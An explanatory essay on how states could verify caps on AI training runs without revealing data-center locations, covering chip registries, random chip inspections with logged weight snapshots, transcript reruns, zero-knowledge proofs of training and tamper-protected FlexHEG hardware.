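# Verifying AI Training Rules Without a Registry of Every Data Center

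## Why a registry of data centers is proposed and resisted

In arms control, verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another party is keeping it. Researchers now study what verification would require for agreements on artificial intelligence, especially limits on training. In training, a developer builds a model by running very large amounts of data through specialized hardware. Governments that fear what the most capable models could do might agree to cap the size of a training run.

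Suppose two rival states agree on such a cap. Each may prefer that both comply, but each would gain by cheating alone because it would end up with the stronger model. Neither can see from outside what the other's computers are doing. Most proposals therefore begin with a data center registry, a list of the sites that house AI chips, held by an international body or shared between the states. But a military planner could use the same list to locate the other side's computing power. Whether states could verify a cap without revealing those locations depends on what the list is for.

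The relevant hardware is the AI chip, a specialized data-center processor such as Nvidia's H100, and the term excludes consumer graphics cards. Engineers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the rules apply to runs above a set number of FLOP, called the compute threshold. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of them need 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real runs take longer because no cluster works at its peak rate throughout. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, so lowering the threshold brings smaller sites under the rules.

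The Verifier checks compliance, and the Prover owns the chips and must show that it complied. In a treaty between two rivals, each state is both Verifier and Prover. Factories called fabs make the chips on silicon wafers. The proposals repeatedly use two cryptographic tools, hash commitments and attestations. A hash commitment is a short published fingerprint of a secret record. The Prover can reveal the record later but cannot change it undetected, because an altered record would give a different fingerprint. An attestation is a statement about what a chip is, what it runs or where it is, signed with a key held inside the chip. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the protection around that key, because anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements.

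### Three tasks for the Verifier

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), any regime that controls AI through its hardware must do three things: keep monitored chips compliant, so that no known facility breaks the agreement; bring new chips under monitoring as they leave the factory; and find hidden chips, meaning existing ones that nobody declared.

The second job affects the third. If every new chip enters a monitored facility, the Verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no more chips can reach undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two jobs to stay manageable as thresholds fall. They expect the third, searching for hidden chips, to fail first, since small sites look like ordinary buildings from outside.

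They then compared the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip location registry, which records chips and the sites that house them, and so contains a data center registry. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, does not include one, but it has inspectors visit sites, which would be hard to do without addresses.

| Measure | Job it serves | Proposals that include it (of 8) |
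|---|---|---|
| Chip location registry | Bring in new chips | 7 |
| On-site inspectors | Keep monitored chips compliant | 7 |
| Chip production tracking | Bring in new chips | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | Find hidden chips | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Keep monitored chips compliant | 5 |
| On-chip verification | Keep monitored chips compliant | 4 |
| Fab inspections | Bring in new chips | 3 |
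| Gathering chips into monitored facilities | Keep monitored chips compliant | 1 |

Koopmanschap and Barten assign the registry to the second job, but the other two also depend on it. Inspectors need it to know where to go, and a site counts as hidden only if it is missing from a list of declared ones. Fab inspections are much rarer, appearing only in the proposals by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. By the same count, four proposals would track chip production without inspecting fabs. This gap is strange because few factories in the world can make these chips, and a fab is far harder to hide than a room full of servers.

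The proposals also differ on the threshold. Four would prohibit training runs above a set figure, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The other four do not specify one. A registry could perhaps leave out most small sites under a 10^27 cap, but not under a 10^24 cap.

### The standard registry scheme

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the usual version of a registry. Each country reports the location of its data centers that house AI chips, identifies and counts the chips in each one, and updates the record with the new owner and location whenever a chip is sold. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If inspections are too infrequent to catch a Prover that moves chips between visits, the parties add perimeter controls and security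 cameras that monitor the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite nuclear weapons treaties as precedent for this degree of shared monitoring.

The registry is only the first half of the check. Once the Verifier knows how many chips a site holds, it can calculate how many chip-hours the site can supply in a year. The Prover then accounts for those hours, workload by workload, and the Verifier tests some of the claims, for instance by rerunning part of a declared workload. The site passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. An accurate chip count is essential because a hidden stock of chips would defeat this calculation.

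Recording chips rather than just buildings lets a Verifier follow the chips from the fab onward, without having to guess which data centers matter. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. Improvements in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, mean that several modest clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

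Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry as highly feasible and think states could have one within a year, since it needs clerks, inspectors and cameras but no new technology. However, millions of AI chips were already in circulation when they wrote, with no central record of them, and a registry requires states to admit foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also describe a technical alternative in which chips attest to their own location, perhaps only roughly. In late 2024 they judged it at least two years away, because the keys inside the chips would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They also say that chips with strong enough built-in controls might one day be governable without anyone locating them. Later work on FlexHEG, a tamper-protected processor beside the AI chip, has developed this idea.

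A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organization that works on AI risk, goes further than listing sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs. The treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and it is the only one of the eight proposals under which states would gather their chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten see a clear advantage in this, because the operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point if monitoring left doubts. Moving chips into a few places and telling a rival where they are makes them easier to inspect, but it also makes them easier for the rival to destroy.

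### Target lists, classified work and trade secrets

Recent attacks give states reason to take that danger seriously. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire suppression systems added water damage. Losing cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline even if the chips are not hit. By August, Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also published a list of 29 technology targets that it planned to strike.

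Iran drew up that list without help from a treaty, which weakens the objection somewhat. Large data centers are hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working mostly from permits, company documents and satellite images, has identified sites that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* adds that most American and Chinese data centers will lie inside national borders, which gives them some protection that sites in the Gulf lack. A rival would therefore learn little from a registry about the locations of the largest campuses that it could not find out alone, though it would learn much more about small or discreet sites. The registry would also supply chip counts, which would help a military planner choose which buildings to hit first.

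Some of those data centers handle classified work, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability runs on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Iran said it hit a site in Bahrain a second time because of Amazon's work for US military intelligence. Listing military sites on the registry would tell a government's rival where the sensitive work happens. The government could leave them off, but a Verifier would then have to accept that some AI chips lie beyond its reach, and a cheater would put its prohibited run there.

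Firms have their own reasons to resist a registry. How fast a company can train its next model depends partly on how many chips it runs, how it connects them and how much of the time it keeps them busy, and competitors would pay for that information. The data centers also contain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy without removing any chips.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

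*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the general problem behind these worries. It models a state that may arm in secret and another state that may monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it not worthwhile, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. For example, an inspection that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base.

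Their condition for a deal without inspections, in which the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence, shows what detection has to achieve. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitoring state notices a covert attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. S is the surplus both sides create by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the monitoring state can offer in return for compliance. G is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that has been caught and punished. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

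With hypothetical values of λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 3, k = 0.05 and δ close to 1, the condition holds when τ is at least about one in six. Detection can therefore be far from certain, so a scheme could withhold part of the registry as long as the Verifier's chance of catching a violation stays above that threshold.

Inspections raise τ, which helps, but in the model they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict and worsen the inspected state's. If that shift is large, no level of access meets both requirements, and the states make no deal.

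Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it no longer had banned weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms each superpower could monitor by itself. AI chips are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring, because a rival can see a big data center from orbit but not the training run inside.

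In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. He borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is fixed, visible and has one use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A training cluster falls between them. It is a large industrial site that uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. A monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilization figures, network traffic and workload details to confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold. The monitor could also use this information to work out how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work.

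Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technology which improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach, because it also improves espionage. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears what a rival might infer restricts the data it provides. This leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and those checks revive the fear of espionage. He proposes a design requirement he calls filterability: the monitored party should be able to confirm for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and the proof of compliance should be separable from everything else. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

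Some analysts doubt that the arms-control model applies to AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap (NIPP 2026). It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, fabs, talent and energy. This objection is weaker against a chip registry than against a treaty on "AI" at large, because chips and fabs are inputs that inspectors can count. It is stronger as a warning about the threshold, since developers are learning to get more from each operation and a run that stays under the cap may still produce a model that the cap was meant to prevent.

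### Four things a scheme may hide

The term "secret registry" is too vague for comparing proposals, because a registry and its inspections reveal several facts. A scheme can hide any of the following four and disclose the rest.

| Fact | What a rival could do with it | Why a Verifier wants it |
|---|---|---|
| The site's address | Plan strikes, sabotage or spying | To send inspectors and notice when chips move |
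| The owner | Single out a firm for theft or pressure, or trace a military program | To add up one party's chips across several sites |
| The number of chips | Estimate national capacity and rank targets | To calculate the largest run the chips could perform |
| The work done | Copy methods, follow the pace of development or expose classified projects | To tell permitted work from a prohibited run |

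A verification scheme can reveal some facts about chips and data centers without revealing others. A chip ownership directory can list each chip's owner by serial number without giving the chip's location. A state could publish its national chip total without disclosing how many chips each site holds. An inspected data center can have a public address and still keep its work private.

The separation has physical limits, though. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so anyone who knows a site's address and can estimate its electricity use can also roughly estimate how many chips it could hold. The number is much easier to hide if the address is hidden too. It also matters who a scheme hides a fact from. A state might tell an international secretariat something it would never tell its rival directly, if it trusted the secretariat to keep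 it secret.

### Where US–China talks stand

Judging by their public statements, the Chinese and US governments are not negotiating a cap on training or a registry of any kind. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another AI dialogue in November, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

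US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to the same report, President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. When Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen later in November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. According to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how that will work.

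Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) that sorts the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They treat the three approaches as complementary, but caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements both countries could accept will need further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

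## Inspecting a random sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the first full verification scheme that tracks chips instead of buildings. The Verifier works from a list of the chips the Prover owns, so it does not need the address of any data center. It picks chips from the list at random and examines them for traces of a prohibited training run. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for months, so even a small sample will probably include one of them.

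The scheme needs AI chips that log what they were training, owners who keep records that explain the log, and a directory of who owns each chip. Without the directory, a Prover could hold back the chips it used to cheat. Shavit assumes that the Prover may be as skilled as a government hacking agency but will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant.

### What each chip records

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights among many chips, and each chip holds a piece called a shard. A shard consists of millions or billions of numbers that change at every training step. Practically no other run would produce the same numbers, so a copy of a shard identifies the run and the stage it had reached.

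Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, make such copies, called weight snapshots. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and sends a copy of the shard to the server's main processor, and the owner stores it. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy and saves it in a small memory on the chip that nothing else can write to. The Verifier later reads only the hash, not the weights. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

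In another version, the chip signs each hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and waits for a reply before it resumes work. Storing the hash on the chip suits an unlisted site better, because the data center can stay cut off from outside networks and no connection reveals its location.

The scheme fails if the owner can install firmware that skips the logging, so chipmakers would sign only versions that log, and the chips would reject unsigned or outdated ones. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the compiled program and the memory region that the owner says holds the weights, so the Verifier can check the claim later.

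### Inspection at a neutral site

Security researchers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Owners have that access, so a log sent remotely would not convince a rival state. But most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from someone who later examines the chip. Chips therefore need only be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, rather than tamper-proof, meaning that interference fails or disables the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends the same standard for treaties and compares it to how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies nuclear commitments.

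An inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one the Verifier requested. A match also confirms that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

The inspection can take place in the data center or at a neutral site. AI chips generally sit in removable servers, so the owner can take out the storage drives and move the server. Shavit offers this option for Provers that do not want foreign inspectors in their buildings. It also lets a state keep its buildings unlisted. The Verifier names a serial number, and the state delivers that chip without disclosing where it came from or how many others are there. The state would also have to prevent rivals from following the truck back to the data center.

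The Verifier needs a complete directory of chips and their owners. Shavit would start it at the few fabs that can make suitable chips. Monitors would follow the wafers through cutting and packaging, make the last holder responsible for anything that went missing, and record each finished chip under its first owner. Owners would report later sales and losses. Random inspections also test the directory, because an owner that cannot produce a listed chip has to explain why.

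The directory reveals who owns chips and how many they own, at least to whoever holds it. States could keep it sealed with hash commitments and open only the entries they need.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the prohibited run and logged it. In slightly rearranged notation, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, s, is:

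s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T), where q = [H / (aTC)] × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

The table explains the symbols and gives values for two cases. One is Shavit's example of a Prover with 100,000 chips. The other applies the formula to roughly today's world stock of AI chips.

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's example | World stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 | 10^27 |
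| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| C | Chips in the directory | 100,000 | 20 million |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 | 365 |
| Tₘ | Monitoring period, in days | 30 | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% | 90% |
| H / (aT) | Chips the run occupies | 314 | 31,700 |
| q | Chance that one inspection exposes the run | 0.30% | 0.15% |
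| 365 × s / Tₘ | Inspections per year | 771 | about 1,530 |

The term H / (aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. A participating chip may not have saved a snapshot yet, so the formula multiplies by the chance that it has. Over 30 days, that chance is 95 percent for a chip that averages one snapshot every ten days. The product is q, so the run is still undetected after n inspections with probability (1 − q)^n, and n has to be large enough to bring this down to 1 − p. The factor Tₘ / T spreads those inspections over the length of the run.

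In Shavit's example, a training run that lasts a year occupies 314 of the Prover's 100,000 chips, and 771 inspections a year, or about 64 a month, give a 90 percent chance of catching it. If the Prover finishes in 30 days instead, it needs about 3,800 chips, and the number of inspections required falls slightly, to 758 a year. The results are close because a slower run uses fewer chips but exposes them to more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that stretching a run out lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

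The larger case treats the whole world as one Prover. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's count of about 20 million frontier AI chips and a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the highest in the eight treaty proposals they compared. About 1,500 inspections a year are enough, or one chip in 13,000. This assumes that the directory is complete, that every chip has the logging firmware and that each is as fast as an H100. If the average chip were three times as fast, three times as many inspections would be needed. The calculation also assumes that chips always work at full speed, which overstates the number of inspections needed, because real runs lose time and need more chips.

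The inspection burden depends heavily on the cap. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central location. For the same 20 million chips, that gives:

| Run to be caught (FLOP) | Chips occupied for a year | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 31,700 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 3,170 | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 317 | 150,000 | 150 |
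| 10^24 | 32 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |

The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A worldwide cap of 10^25 FLOP would need a staff of similar size, but the lowest cap among the eight proposals, 10^24 FLOP, would need more than five times as many.

The formula guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H. A snapshot saved before a run passes the cap doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped in time. To catch a run that barely exceeds 10^27 FLOP, the Verifier would set H at half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections to about 3,000 a year.

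Snapshots also slow down training, since chips that work in step may all have to wait while one is frozen. A 10^27 FLOP run completed in 30 days would use about 386,000 chips, and at 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, one of them would freeze every 2.2 seconds. If each pause held up the whole run for 20 milliseconds, training would slow by about 1 percent. The parties could cut the rate to one snapshot per chip every 30 days, which would remove two-thirds of the pauses but require 50 percent more inspections. At this scale the Verifier could easily carry out the extra inspections.

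A treaty may not need a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. In the earlier hypothetical example using Coe and Vaynman's model, a one-in-six chance was enough to deter a violation. About 120 inspections a year would give that chance of detecting a 10^27 FLOP training run.

### Checking a training transcript

A logged hash shows only that some unknown set of weights was in the chip's memory. To connect the hash to a training run, the owner has to supply a training transcript, which contains the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the model saw it, and intermediate copies of the full weights, called checkpoints. Scher and Thiergart include a registry of such transcripts among their mechanisms. They also describe a simpler registry that lists only the type and size of each workload, but warn that owners could probably falsify it, since nobody would rerun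 the work.

Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, and no company would hand over its data and weights. Shavit's answer is to rerun small parts on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted. It has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The check goes as follows:

1. The owner gives the Verifier hashes of the transcript.
2. The Verifier chooses a few segments to test.
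3. The owner loads the real data, settings and weights for those segments into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster restarts training from one checkpoint, runs it to the next and compares the result with the weights the owner reported and the shard the chip logged.
5. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed or failed.

The cluster can then test whatever the rule covers, such as the total FLOP used or the finished model's score on an agreed benchmark. It can be located anywhere both parties accept, so this check does not expose a data center either. Some other schemes instead rerun work inside the monitored site. The owner has to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a shard alone does not show the size of the run it came from.

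The partial rerun comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model. The Verifier accepts a segment if the recomputed weights are within a small distance ε of the reported ones. Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that pass this test. A state breaking a treaty could also forge one more easily than a thief claiming someone else's model, because the state has the genuine transcript to start from and might be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run itself.

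Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript. The Verifier must accept honest transcripts almost every time and finish the check within a set amount of computation, J. A forger who uses less than a much larger amount, F, must have almost no chance of passing off a transcript with data or settings substantially different from those actually used. Shavit left designing such a protocol as an open problem.

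Some rules would make forgery harder. If every run has to start from random weights generated from a short seed, a Prover cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. The chips could also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when the Prover cannot yet know which weights the snapshots will record. This is harder to do for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during the run. The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger does not know every test the transcript must pass.

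*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) starts with checks for forgery that need little compute. Models do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so their performance at successive checkpoints gives evidence of whether they saw the data when the Prover says they did. The Verifier also compares how far the weights moved in each segment of training and can rerun the segments that look unusual. It also reruns some randomly chosen segments as a baseline, in case the Prover added extra data to all of them.

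These tests are not yet secure. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an attack that changes selected behaviors of a model while staying within a test's margin of error. The attack got past both proof-of-learning and the memorization test, each in at least one setting.

### Why honest reruns differ

The Verifier needs the margin of error ε because even an honest rerun rarely gives identical weights. A chip rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digits from a + (b + c), and chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel do not always add them in the same order. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites tests on H100s in which the outputs of two common operations varied by up to about 3 and 5 millionths per element, respectively. Each training step builds on the one before, so the differences accumulate. If the Verifier sets ε wide enough to tolerate them, a cheater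 can hide changes that fall within the same margin.

One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes low-level routines that make training repeatable bit for bit with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek built them for its own debugging, which suggests that developers might accept a treaty that requires similar routines. The slowdown varies by operation, though. *Kernel Contracts* reports a slowdown of up to 37.9 percent on Nvidia's H800 for the backward pass of the attention mechanism, a demanding part of training.

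A training run that repeats exactly on one kind of chip may give a different result on another, so a trusted cluster would need the same chips as the original run. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of operations across different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s. Anyone can replay any step of that run on a single machine, even one with an Apple processor, and get exactly the same result. In benchmarks on the same cluster, training this way took 5.2 times as long as with optimized software. The actual run also hashed the training state at every step, which raised the figure to about 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues published the data and the weights, so their demonstration of exact replay did not have to keep anything secret.

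*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of Nvidia's matrix units on an ordinary processor, without changing the developer's software. Its results matched the units' output exactly in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and the Verifier only needs to know which model of chip was used. Matrix multiplication makes up most of training but not all of it, so this method covers only part of a full replay.

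Su and colleagues accept the drift and try to measure it better. They compare gradients, the corrections that training computes for the weights, after measuring how much these differ between honestly run machines. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and checking added 14.3 percent to the computation. Saving evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage almost 2,000-fold.

The method would need changes before two rival states could use it. Su and colleagues tested it on further training of existing models, which involves much smaller runs than frontier training. The method does not keep the data private during a dispute, although a trusted cluster might solve that. It also relies on financial deposits to discourage cheating, and these would do little to deter a state seeking a strategic advantage.

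### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A trusted cluster is hard to set up between states that suspect each other of tampering with hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs might make one unnecessary. This cryptographic technique lets a Prover show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. But Shavit concluded in 2023 that such proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of parameters.

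The main problem is still the computing time that proofs require. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

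Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving the training out of the proof. The owner commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the owner cannot tune the model to the test. The owner then proves how well the model predicts that text. From timings of the main components on one Nvidia A100, they estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Such a proof could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, but not a compute threshold, because it doesn't show how much training produced the weights.

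*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for proving the training itself. The owner would commit in advance to the model's structure, data and starting weights. During training, the chips would commit to their intermediate results with Merkle trees. A Merkle tree condenses a long list into one fingerprint and lets the owner later prove that an entry is in the list without showing the rest. The auditor would pick steps and entries at random, and the owner would prove that those entries follow from the committed inputs. The arithmetic resembles that of chip inspections. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will miss them all with a probability of about 10^−20.

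Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, since the owner proves only samples. The previous estimate, which they take from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), was an overhead of about 500,000 times. Most of the remaining cost comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s. The 2 to 10 percent figure is a projection for a system that does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems.

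They consider the riskiest of these to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight should change) for a network of at least a million parameters, which they write that nobody has demonstrated. Kaizen's result with 10 million parameters contradicts this, unless they mean a proof in the number formats that AI chips use, which earlier systems replaced with simpler arithmetic. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models, which include many leading models and use only part of their network for each word.

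The owner's commitments could describe a run that never happened, so the auditor needs independent evidence of the traffic between servers. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor installs a recording device in the data center. This is another drawback for a state that wants to keep its sites unlisted, because an outsider has to go there. The weaker version relies on network cards that attest to their own firmware, but a capable state could subvert those cards more easily.

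Other researchers treat zero-knowledge proofs as a distant option. Ansari rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. Partial reruns on a trusted cluster seem closer to being usable, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop both the clusters and tests that can spot a forged transcript.

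### Chips and owners the sample can miss

Shavit's calculation covers only chips that are in the directory and have accurate logs. In 2023 owners had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The world's stock has grown enormously since then. At full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, so a Prover could carry out the prohibited run in the worldwide example with half a percent of the 20 million chips. Unless a separate search finds the older chips, inspectors can be confident of catching only runs that are too large for those chips to perform.

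Exemptions create a similar gap. Scientists use AI chips for climate models and other work unrelated to AI, and the firmware has no simple way to tell this work apart from training. Running a finished model is easier to handle, because the weights in memory should match a transcript that the owner already has. Shavit concludes that some chips will have to go without logging until someone finds a reliable way to recognize training, and that the Verifier should press the Prover to reduce the number of these chips over time. Until then, the Prover chooses which of its chips the guarantee covers. A government would probably want to exempt its military chips first, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

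Owners can also collude, and a government could order its companies to do so. If 50 companies each lend a few hundred chips to a shared run, an audit of any one company is much less likely to find it. Inspectors can counter this by sampling all owners' chips as a single pool. This works for very large runs, as the worldwide example shows, but it requires every country with a substantial stock of chips to join the directory.

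Even with a complete directory, inspectors could not be sure that the logs are accurate, because the company that writes the firmware may be based in the country under inspection. China would have to trust that American chips contain no hidden way to switch off the logging, and the United States would have to trust the same of Chinese chips. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the security components, so that each side can look for such backdoors. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around on-chip verification until research on problems like this one makes substantial progress.

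A further weakness is that the formula is designed to catch a run within 30 days after it ends, when the owner already has the model and may have copied the weights to places no inspector knows about. The Verifier can try to catch runs earlier by setting H well below the cap and sampling continuously, but this requires more inspections. Even then, the chips in this scheme only keep records and do not block prohibited runs.

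## Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Shavit's inspectors can find a prohibited training run only from the traces it leaves. If every AI chip reliably blocked such runs, nobody would need to look for them or know where the chips were. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is based on this idea. A tamper-protected processor beside the AI chip checks the chip's work against agreed rules. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept.

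*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, makes the strongest claim for this approach, which is that local checks remove the need for chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections. A Verifier could then work without the information that a registry and inspections reveal. But a footnote excludes the security of the assembly chain from the proposal, including "fab detection and inspection". Someone would still have to find the fabs and check what they make, because a chip made without the extra processor would not enforce any rules.

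### Inside the enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) divides the device into a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The paper is the engineering part of a series that ARIA commissioned.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that reads what the AI chip is doing and checks whether the rules allow it. Chipmakers keep the designs of their AI chips secret, but they could publish the design of this much simpler part. Outsiders could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen finished processors. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat random pieces of the AI chip's work and see whether the results match.

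To stop a run, the guarantee processor has to control what the AI chip may load. Petrie and Aarne place an interlock on the path that data and instructions take to the chip. The closer the interlock is to the chip, the faster it has to work. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighboring chips and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favor putting the interlock in the network card, which links a server to the rest of the cluster, partly because another company can make a replacement card. Amazon already uses its own network cards to keep customers' workloads apart. A network card handles only the traffic that leaves the server, so the chips inside a server would probably have to share one enclosure.

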